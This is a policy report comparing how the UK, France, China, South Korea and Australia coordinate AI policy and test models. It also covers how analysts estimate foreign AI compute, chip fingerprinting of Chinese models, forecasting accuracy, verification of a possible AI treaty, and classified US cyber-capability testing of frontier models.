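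AISI is part of the science department, but it is less separate from policy than that suggests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so she both helps to run the tests and recommends what to do about the results. If Burnham asks her whether to press for a new law, she has to keep her preference from affecting what she tells him about the test results. This is a smaller version of Clayton's difficulty, even though AISI does not collect secrets.

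AISI also depends on American goodwill. For a time in 2026 the White House blocked Britain's access to the newest American models. It relented after Narayan lobbied, and on 12 October he announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits work with the leading developers and the US government. No British law allowed AISI to force the companies to give it access, and its skill made no difference once Washington objected.

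New powers may not come soon. Narayan promised stronger legal protections in the same speech. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The idea of reporting serious AI incidents was still under consideration. The government has been more willing to provide money. Later that month it announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Associated Press put the institute's annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI.

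Oversight follows the same split as the work. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, examines the spy agencies and can see secret papers, while judges who serve as commissioners review warrants for interception and hacking. AISI answers to ministers and to ordinary parliamentary committees, which usually meet in public. A joint project between AISI and GCHQ could be hard for either side to oversee fully, since the MPs who know most about AI may lack access to the secret part.

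### France

French AI policy has no single coordinator, which caused problems for years. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, examined the first phase of the country's AI strategy, which began in 2018. It found that running the strategy had depended on complicated interactions among many actors, and that the state kept poor track of the €1.3 billion it eventually spent. The court also found that the second phase, with another €1.1 billion, began without any prior evaluation.

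France's junior minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, now leads on AI policy and is attached to the economy ministry. The government is also turning its digital directorate into an authority called ARIANE, which FrenchWeb's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* describes as a reference point for the state's own use of AI. A separate body that works for the prime minister, the secretariat-general for defence and national security (SGDSN), handles security questions.

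The SGDSN prepares decisions that several ministries must carry out. In October 2026 President Macron held a defence council, his forum for the most serious security decisions, entirely on AI. The SGDSN prepares the papers for these councils. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* notes that the legal list of subjects for such councils includes nuclear deterrence, intelligence and economic security but not AI, which the president's office brought in under national security. On 19 November the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, called five ministers, including Le Hénanff and the economy minister, to the SGDSN's offices over what he considered an unprecedented cyber threat. Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”, Lecornu fait passer la protection de l’État* reports that he confirmed a shift of money from new digital services to protection and accepted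 that some projects would be late.

This resembles Clayton's job as a coordinator, but the SGDSN doesn't run spies, and France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to the defence ministry. The official closest to the American DNI is the national coordinator for intelligence and counterterrorism, who advises Macron from the Élysée and is not known to lead AI policy. The SGDSN is not entirely separate from intelligence work, however. Its *Rapport d'activité 2024* includes in its staff count the unit that handles wiretaps for the intelligence services on the prime minister's authority. The secretariat also houses VIGINUM, which looks for foreign manipulation of online debate, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which has roughly 700 people.

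France separates cyber defence from attack more clearly than Britain does. A British company that reports a software flaw to the NCSC is telling a part of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign networks, whereas a French company would report it to ANSSI, which leaves espionage to other services. ANSSI will also soon become a powerful regulator if parliament finishes a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly passed in November. The bill would require some 15,000 organisations to meet security obligations and report incidents within 24 hours, and the most critical could be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is still uncertain whether the bill will cover companies that make AI tools, although deputies added software publishers in committee.

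### INESIA, an institute without a legal existence

Model testing in France is the responsibility of the national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, which opened on 31 January 2025. INESIA brings together four existing organisations: ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of experts who help the state regulate digital platforms. Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation* reports that the government created no new legal body for it. The SGDSN and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly. In July 2026, Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* still called it a "future" institute.

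Its programme for 2026 and 2027 has eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*. In one, ANSSI works with licensed testing laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency to list known attacks on AI products and develop tests for outside auditors. In another, the members study systemic risks such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction, for which outsiders have mostly had to rely on developers' own claims about what their models can do. LeMagIT also reported that the most important results had no public delivery dates.

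The members have experience evaluating AI. LNE (2025) says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over fifteen years, many on language processing, image processing or robotics. This work is good preparation for designing fair tests, though a speech transcription score does not show whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen. Inria has since started a €13.5 million evaluation programme, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) announced in October.

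Access is the harder problem. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau"*, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, says that a model can't be properly evaluated if its developer refuses to share information such as its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. He wants Inria to build tests good enough that companies will see some benefit in talking to it. AISI gained its access partly in this way, but it started earlier and with more money.

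France also shares its regulatory power with Brussels. The EU's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, and INESIA's job is to give French regulators tools and scientific advice. A July 2026 agreement between France and Germany on evaluating models is meant partly to strengthen the AI Office, but it named no projects or budget.

Almost nothing is public about who in France assesses Chinese or American AI. The DGSE probably does much of this work, since foreign technology is a normal target for a foreign intelligence service. Parliament has a joint delegation on intelligence that meets in secret, and an independent commission gives its opinion on requests to use surveillance. The SGDSN is easier to examine. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16* (2025) records a November 2025 hearing, open to the press, in which the defence committee questioned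 the SGDSN's head, Nicolas Roche. One of his directors appeared the following May. The Sénat also reviews the SGDSN's budget, which was due to rise by €23 million to €318 million in 2026.

### China

The Chinese Communist Party decides AI policy and holds its most important discussions in private. Xi Jinping chairs the party's Central National Security Commission, which sets the direction on security for every ministry. After a meeting in May 2023, the commission called for better security governance of data and AI, according to a short official summary. The commission doesn't publish its full membership or its papers, so it is hard to tell whether AI takes up much of its time. Economic work on AI is more visible. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan in August 2025 to spread AI through industry and public services, and the state planning commission and the technology ministries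 are responsible for carrying out much of it.

China's Ministry of State Security combines foreign espionage with domestic counterintelligence, roughly like a merger of the CIA and part of the FBI. Since August 2023 it has run a public account on WeChat, the messaging service that most Chinese people use. Its posts have warned that employees may leak secrets by typing them into AI tools, that enemies can poison training data, and that fake videos can spread rumours. These warnings are useful evidence of what the ministry wants citizens to be careful about, but poor evidence of what it tells Xi about American laboratories, because an agency has little reason to publish its best secrets. A research institute attached to the ministry, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, publishes on foreign AI policy, but readers can't know how closely its articles follow the ministry's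 secret assessments.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the public and is also the office of a Communist Party commission on internet affairs. Its 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion. Under a February 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

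China's regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, a power that American testers lack. However, much of the testing concerns political and social content, so a model could pass by refusing to discuss a banned subject and still be very good at hacking. Chinese researchers also study more dangerous capabilities, notably at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In February 2025, several institutions formed a China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country among foreign safety institutes. It isn't clear that the laboratory or the association can delay a release.

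China's internet regulator issued the 2023 rules with six other bodies, including the planning commission, the science ministry and the police ministry, but not the Ministry of State Security. This is decent evidence that the security ministry doesn't lead ordinary AI regulation. It is much weaker evidence about decisions inside Xi's commission, where the minister may have considerable influence. No independent body publicly checks the ministry's work, and the party that directs it is also its main supervisor.

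### South Korea and Australia

South Korea gives its spy agency an unusually visible role. The National Intelligence Service gathers intelligence and protects government networks, and in February 2025 it publicly criticised the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It said the app collected too much personal data, including typing patterns that could identify a user, and warned government bodies to take care. Days later the privacy regulator, a civilian agency acting under its own law, recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads in South Korea, and the company agreed.

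South Korea's basic law on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for a national committee under the president and gives much of the daily work to the science ministry. A safety institute inside a public research laboratory tests models. The law did not give the intelligence service control of AI policy, but it excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, so the service's systems can be exempt from the rules that apply to a hospital or a bank. A committee of the National Assembly oversees the service, mostly in secret.

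In Australia the nearest equivalent of the DNI is the director-general of national intelligence, who runs the Office of National Intelligence, coordinates the other agencies and reports to the prime minister. Under its 2018 statute, the office assesses foreign affairs and leads the intelligence community. The industry department is responsible for AI policy and for the country's AI safety institute, which the government announced in November 2025. Ministers could copy the American arrangement by appointing the director-general, but nothing public suggests that they have tried.

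### The answers side by side

| Country | Who coordinates AI policy | Who assesses foreign AI | Who tests models | Who oversees the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Prime minister and AI minister | JIC, drawing on GCHQ, MI6 and others | AISI, in the science department | Intelligence and Security Committee and judges for the spy agencies; ordinary committees for AISI |
| France | AI minister; SGDSN on security | Probably the DGSE, with few public details | INESIA's four members | Parliament's intelligence delegation and a surveillance commission; open committees for SGDSN |
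| China | Party leadership and State Council | Probably the Ministry of State Security and the military | Companies, under the internet regulator's rules | The party |
| South Korea | President's committee and science ministry | National Intelligence Service, at least in part | Safety institute in a public laboratory | National Assembly's intelligence committee |
| Australia | Industry department | Office of National Intelligence | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Parliament's intelligence committee and an inspector-general |

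The United States is the only one of these six countries whose intelligence chief is publicly known to lead AI policy, though China could have a similar arrangement that outsiders can't see. The other governments' choices are only weak evidence against the American design, because Britain and France have no official with the DNI's combination of rank, budget and authority over agencies. Australia is a better comparison because it has such an official and still gave AI policy to its industry department.

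## Estimating other countries' AI progress

Most governments rely on their intelligence agencies to judge how advanced foreign AI is, whichever body coordinates AI policy. If the US president asks whether a particular Chinese laboratory will match the best American model within a year, analysts can't answer directly. They break the question into smaller ones: how many chips the laboratory has, whether it has the electricity to run them, how well its researchers use them, and how good its latest model is.

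### Chips, buildings and people

Large chip purchases leave records such as invoices, bank transfers and customs declarations. Megaspeed is a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records described in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence agencies identify businesswoman close to Nvidia chief as Beijing asset*. To convert that sum into a number of chips, an analyst needs a price per chip. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* puts the cost of each installed chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation at roughly $70,000, which implies about 69,000 chips. The real number may be higher, because the earliest purchases probably included older and cheaper chips.

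Sales records don't show who ends up using the chips. Megaspeed rented computing capacity to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and US investigators suspect that some of its chips also entered China illegally. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two US-based buyers with Chinese owners. Official statements may not help much either. In November 2026 Clayton said that China appeared to have obtained advanced chips despite export controls. Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says* notes that he relied on allegations in an indictment and did not say which chips or how many.

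Satellite images offer a separate check, because chips need power and cooling. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images probably can't be used to tell an AI data centre from other data centres, or perhaps even from other industrial buildings. Infrared images help a little, because chips that run constantly may keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures all day. This can suggest that a site is busy, but not what it is computing.

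Intercepted messages and human sources can fill that gap. An engineer might complain to a colleague that a training run has crashed for the third time, or a cooling contractor might tell a case officer which chips a data center uses. But this material can be hard to interpret. The finding that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese asset drew on classified intelligence, as Swan, Haberman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*. At a later briefing, officials said they had no indication that she had disclosed significant intelligence, according to Business Today's *No evidence Alice Huang was directed by Chinese intelligence to spy*. Nobody disputed her contact with China's security services, but officials disagreed about what it meant. Some considered her links circumstantial, because China can compel business leaders to stay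 in contact with those services. Others thought that passing on any information would make her a spy.

Published papers are easy to obtain, and in them Chinese laboratories often describe the size of a model, the amount of text they trained it on and the methods that made training cheaper. Analysts still have to look for exaggerations and omissions, since a company has commercial reasons to overstate its efficiency and legal reasons not to mention restricted chips.

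### What a released model reveals

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and measure how well they write software or find security flaws. These tests give the best direct evidence of what a company can do, but outsiders can't run them until the weights are published, and the company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

The weights can also show which chips a developer used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Six models released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The companies' earlier models matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation.

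The method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a new model with before training. Software generates these numbers by dividing the job among the chip's processor cores, so chips with different core counts produce different arrangements of numbers. Hopper chips have 132 cores and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. Traces of the arrangement survive training. The researchers recovered these traces, generated new starting numbers with different core counts and looked for a match. The correlation broke down when they changed the counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

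They also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. This is good evidence that the fingerprint identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers. It is weaker evidence about the months of training that followed, which could have happened on other machines. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* adds that the findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

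The researchers also estimated that the companies had used about 12,000 Blackwell chips across five training runs, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000 (Barik, *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*). They were not confident in these numbers, which depend on assumptions about how long and how efficiently the chips ran. A laboratory that wants to hide its hardware could now generate the starting numbers on an old chip, so the method may work less well in future.

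### What secrecy adds

Much of this work needs no secret access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates the computing power used to train published models. It also uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate the power capacity of large data centres. Outsiders with enough chips and skilled testers can test open models as thoroughly as the NSA can. Outside estimates are weaker where companies disclose little. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40 per cent of the models it examined.

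Secret collection is most useful for learning what a laboratory hasn't disclosed and may never disclose, such as an unreleased model, a military customer or a chip order placed through a front company. An intercept might also reveal that a laboratory plans to start a large training run in March, months before outsiders could test the resulting model.

The disadvantage is that fewer people can check the work. According to Unemployment Labs, US officials and press reports had alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips, but nobody had published technical evidence, so readers had to decide whether to trust the claim. Once the fingerprints were public, any engineer with the right chips could try to reproduce them. The fingerprints make the officials' claim more credible, but they can't show whether the officials had good reasons for it at the time.

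### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Analysts estimate it with a simple formula:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer achieves. Chips lose time while they wait for data from one another or while engineers replace broken machines.

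Suppose satellite pictures and purchase records suggest 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a Hopper chip. A source says the training run took 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and the analyst assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The analyst knows these inputs only roughly. The site might hold 60,000 chips or 150,000, and the engineers might achieve 30 per cent utilisation or 50.

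| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 60,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |

The high figure is about four times the low one. The true figure is more likely to be near the middle, because the extremes require two errors in the same direction. But the table also uses a single chip speed and run length, and either could be wrong. If the run lasted 120 days, every result would be a third higher. Mistaking Blackwell chips for Hopper chips would cause a larger error, since a Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast.

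The analyst can use this to decide what information to seek next. A source who can identify the chips would narrow the estimate more than another photograph of the roof.

### Algorithms and copying

Two laboratories can use the same amount of compute and get very different models. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a year's advantage in algorithms is equivalent to having almost three times as much compute. If the analyst does not know whether the Chinese laboratory's methods are a year ahead or a year behind, the range of 1.4 to 5.8 × 10²⁶ widens to roughly 0.5 to 16.5 × 10²⁶ in effective compute, so the uncertainty about algorithms is larger than the uncertainty about chips.

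A laboratory can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek showed how little computing power this takes when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It trained several much smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce, and they became far better at mathematics. A company can do the same with a rival's model by sending it large numbers of questions. An agency that counted the company's chips would miss almost all of the resulting ability.

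Satellites can't detect either of these shortcuts, but papers reveal some new algorithms, and American companies can look for suspicious patterns in their customers' questions. Analysts should treat a compute estimate as only one part of the evidence about a country's progress, because tests of the finished model measure the combined effect of everything its developer did.

### Likelihood and confidence

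The president needs a judgement in words he can use, and vague words can mislead him. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, American military planners thought it had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

US analysts now attach fixed probability ranges to their terms. Under a directive that the DNI's office issued in 2015, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts separately rate their confidence, usually as low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement.

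The analyst in the example might write: "The laboratory will likely match the best American model within a year. We have low confidence in this judgement because we do not know which chips it is using." The first sentence is about the laboratory, and the second is about the analyst's evidence. An official who reads this should expect the judgement to change if a good source appears. A judgement of "likely" with high confidence would have the same odds but would be less likely to change next month.

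The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. A minister who hears "likely, with low confidence" may conclude that the event is unlikely.

### What the annual threat assessments say

In their unclassified annual threat assessment, US intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030 (ODNI, 2025). They described a boom in Chinese generative AI and judged that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. They also said that Chinese companies had made advanced chips with older equipment but would struggle to produce them in large numbers and at high quality without the newest lithography machines.

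In its next assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. It repeated the claim about 2030 but left out "almost certainly" without explaining why. The agencies also wrote that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars and that humans must keep control of the machines. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the agencies increasingly treated AI as a strategic matter but did not discuss its use in disinformation. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the assessment understated cyber risks.

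In public, the agencies mostly describe what China wants. Neither year's main passage on AI estimates how many months China is behind or how many advanced chips it has, though the classified version may well include such figures. Judgements about aims are hard to check against results, because China may have aimed to be first even if it is still second in 2031. The 2025 remark about chip production is more useful because readers can later compare it with what Chinese factories made.

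### The Soviet bomb that came early

American analysts faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when they had to estimate Soviet progress on the atomic bomb, a secret technology that depended on scarce material. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates. In October 1946 they expected the Soviet Union to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

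National Security Archive documents show that CIA analysts were still repeating the 1953 date after the explosion, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test. Some other estimates were even further off. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years.

The estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was based mainly on how much uranium it could get. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the country had little, and Western governments were restricting its access to ore and equipment. The analysts assumed that these controls were working. They also assumed that the Soviet project would take about as long as the American one, although Soviet scientists had help from captured German experts and stolen secrets, and had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb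 was possible.

There was good evidence against this view. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that his plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium every month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium can be used to turn uranium ore into metal, and the analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Shipping papers confirmed that some of the calcium went to a known uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures. But the analysts believed the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to use so much calcium, so they trusted the geological surveys and set the engineer's report aside.

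The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the CIA tracked Soviet production of heavy water, one of two materials that could help make plutonium, without knowing that the Soviets had chosen the other, graphite. The CIA also gave the Soviet bomb surprisingly little attention. Of about 80 estimates that its main analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was solely about the bomb.

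Chips now play much the same role as uranium did before the Soviet bomb test of 1949. An analyst who assumes that export controls are working may dismiss evidence of a large Chinese training run on the grounds that China cannot have enough chips, and this is the most useful warning from 1949. The analogy is weaker in other ways, since Chinese companies release models that anyone can test, whereas the Soviet Union kept its bomb designs secret. The warning would apply more strongly if China's best laboratories stopped publishing.

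One failure can't show whether intelligence agencies usually underestimate rivals. They have also overestimated them, as with Iraq's weapons in 2002. In the late 1950s, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

### Measuring forecasts by the hundred

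A better test is to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) did this with 1,514 forecasts made in Canadian intelligence reports from March 2005 to December 2011. According to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014), the forecasts came from two teams, which covered the Middle East and Africa.

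The researchers could score the reports because each judgement had a numerical probability. David Mandel writes in Policy Options that, for example, a statement that two countries were "very unlikely" to start an offensive war within six months counted as a probability of one in ten. The researchers then looked at calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if events that analysts rate at 90 per cent happen about nine times in ten. Discrimination is good if analysts give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

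The Canadian analysts did very well on both. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and everyone did better on easier questions. The analysts' main error was being too cautious, especially on forecasts that mattered more for policy. *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014) quotes *The Economist*'s summary that the predictions were right about three-quarters of the time.

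Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers praised the study in *Judging political judgment* (2014), but doubted that its results were comparable with Tetlock's earlier research, which had found political experts to be poor forecasters. Scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Most pairs of countries don't go to war in any given six months, so an analyst can score well by predicting that nothing will change. That strategy would fail badly in AI, where the best model may be out of date within months.

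The Canadian practice could transfer to AI more easily than the results. An agency could ask its analysts for the probability that a Chinese laboratory will release a model above a certain test score by a certain date, then record how often such forecasts prove correct. Few agencies appear to do this on any subject. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organisations do not actively track their accuracy and so don't know how accurate their forecasts are.

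### Can outsiders beat analysts with secrets?

Tetlock and Mellers also helped run a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some participants were consistently more accurate than others. The best predictors of accuracy included cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons.

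In November 2013 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the best of these amateurs had been about 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. The claim became famous but is weakly supported, because it came from an unnamed person and the comparison wasn't part of the published study. Part of the gap might also come from how the organisers combined individual forecasts, since a good statistical method can improve the combined forecast of an average crowd.

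In a more careful comparison in 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that a prediction market among intelligence staff was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But the people in this market had security clearances too, so the result doesn't show how accurate outsiders would be. The comparison was also uneven, because market participants gave exact probabilities, while readers had to infer probabilities from the wording of the reports.

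Outsiders are probably best at AI questions whose answers will become public, such as when DeepSeek will release its next model or how it will score. They are much less likely to estimate correctly how many chips are in an undisclosed military cluster. An agency could easily put both kinds of question to its own analysts, give some of the same questions to an outside group, and compare the scores on those. Until somebody publishes such a comparison for AI, the 30 per cent figure is a poor reason to prefer either group.

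### How people misread DeepSeek

DeepSeek said in a technical report in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type made for the Chinese market and had cost about $5.6 million. It released R1, a model that reasons through problems at length, on 20 January 2025. Many people concluded that China could match American AI for a few million dollars, and a week after R1's release Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, which removed almost $600 billion from its market value.

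DeepSeek had said plainly that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. Its account of the final training run was also believable, because its figures were consistent with each other. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces and then by six. For V3 that means 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The number of chips and about 54 days of training give the same answer if the chips ran at roughly 35 per cent of their top speed, which is plausible.

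DeepSeek's V3 was surprisingly capable for how little compute it used. It beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, on many tests, although Meta had used more than ten times as much compute, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An analyst who ranked the two companies by compute would have put DeepSeek far behind. OpenAI then said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. That could explain part of the result, but not the efficient design that DeepSeek had described in its papers.

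DeepSeek's V3 model had been available for a month before the market reacted, so the market's failure was mostly due to inattention. It is not known whether intelligence agencies did any better, because they have published no forecasts about DeepSeek from before its release. The threat assessment published two months after the market reaction mentioned only that many Chinese models had appeared quickly.

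Anyone who had learned from DeepSeek's V3 that Chinese laboratories could manage with few and inferior chips would have been wrong to assume that this was still true of V4, released in April 2026. Unemployment Labs found fingerprints of Blackwell chips in both versions of V4 and, according to Financial Express, estimated that the larger one needed thousands of them for two to three months. A good analyst would have seen V3's efficiency as compatible with demand for better chips, since a laboratory with clever methods also benefits from more compute.

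### Checking compliance with an AI agreement

The same methods could help governments check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI. No such treaty is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft. Under it, governments would gather their AI chips in places where others could monitor them. They would also promise, as in many nuclear agreements, not to interfere with one another's "national technical means", the arms-control term for a country's own satellites and other remote sensors.

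If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the laboratory in the earlier example would be in breach, because even the low estimate is 1.4 × 10²⁶. If the limit were 3 × 10²⁶, the same evidence couldn't show whether the laboratory was in breach, because the estimates range from well below the limit to well above it. Negotiators would therefore need to know how accurate the estimates are before choosing a limit.

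Satellites are most useful for finding large sites, though intelligence agencies probably already know where most of these are, according to the draft's commentary. Agencies could also use satellites to watch for new power lines and chip factories. For underground sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests geophysical sensors, which agencies already use to detect digging.

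Small sites are much harder to find. A government could divide 100,000 chips among ten buildings that draw 15 megawatts each, and the buildings might look like ordinary data centres from above. Training across separate sites used to be impractical, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes its growing success as a problem for satellites and inspections. The paper presents more promising options in whistleblowers and in tracking each chip from the factory onwards, which could work even if the chips were scattered. Data centres need specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records might reveal an undeclared site.

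An intercepted order to move chips before an inspection would be stronger evidence than any photograph, and a human source could say what the chips were for. But other countries would have reason to doubt a public accusation of cheating unless the accusing government showed some of its evidence, and it might lose the source by doing so. Inspectors can help because an intelligence agency can tell them which building to visit, and they can then report what they find.

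Inspectors could use other tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes cameras in data centres and design checks, like those nuclear inspectors already carry out, to make sure that a building has no hidden rooms full of chips. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes tests of AI models on dozens of hardware and software set-ups. In nearly all cases, a fixed set-up gave exactly the same results each time, and some set-ups left distinctive small numerical differences. An inspector with access to a model's outputs might use these differences to check whether a company was running it on the machines it had declared, but a government that was cheating would have good reason to refuse that access.

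Even perfect knowledge of a country's chips would not be enough to verify a treaty limit on training compute, because satellite images don't show whether a busy data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers with a permitted one. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit over time. If the compute needed for a given result continued to halve every eight months, a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken 8 × 10²⁶. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, or every government could obey the treaty and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

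## Secret testing of frontier models

Analysts have to estimate what an unreleased Chinese model can do, but an American company can give its model to the government for testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up tests of how well such models can hack, with the questions and pass mark kept secret.

### What a capability test is

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. To measure hacking ability, testers typically give the model ordinary hacking tools, place it in a practice network and record how far it gets in a fixed number of attempts. The score also depends on the test conditions, because a model that fails in one hour might succeed in ten.

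Testers usually want a version without safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise they might mistake a refusal for an inability. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, developers often give models to CAISI with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Some tests are secret because the questions would reveal sensitive information. Suppose the NSA knows of a flaw in a common brand of router and wants to see whether a model can find it. Publishing the question would reveal the flaw. A test on nuclear weapons has the same problem, since only people with access to real designs can tell whether the model's answer would work. Publishing results can also be dangerous. A report that one model reliably gets past a particular firewall would help attackers choose a tool and a target.

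A more ordinary reason to hide test questions is that models learn from published ones and then score too well. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that makes AI tests, says that a trustworthy test needs data the models have never seen. This justifies withholding the questions but not the results, just as examiners keep school exams secret until the day but still publish the grades.

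### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Under the White House text, the treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, the Commerce Department standards institute that houses CAISI.

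The order then requires the NSA's director to make a "determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. Commerce is not on this shorter list. CAISI has tested more commercial models than most of the bodies involved, but it is guaranteed a say only in designing the benchmark, and only through its parent institute.

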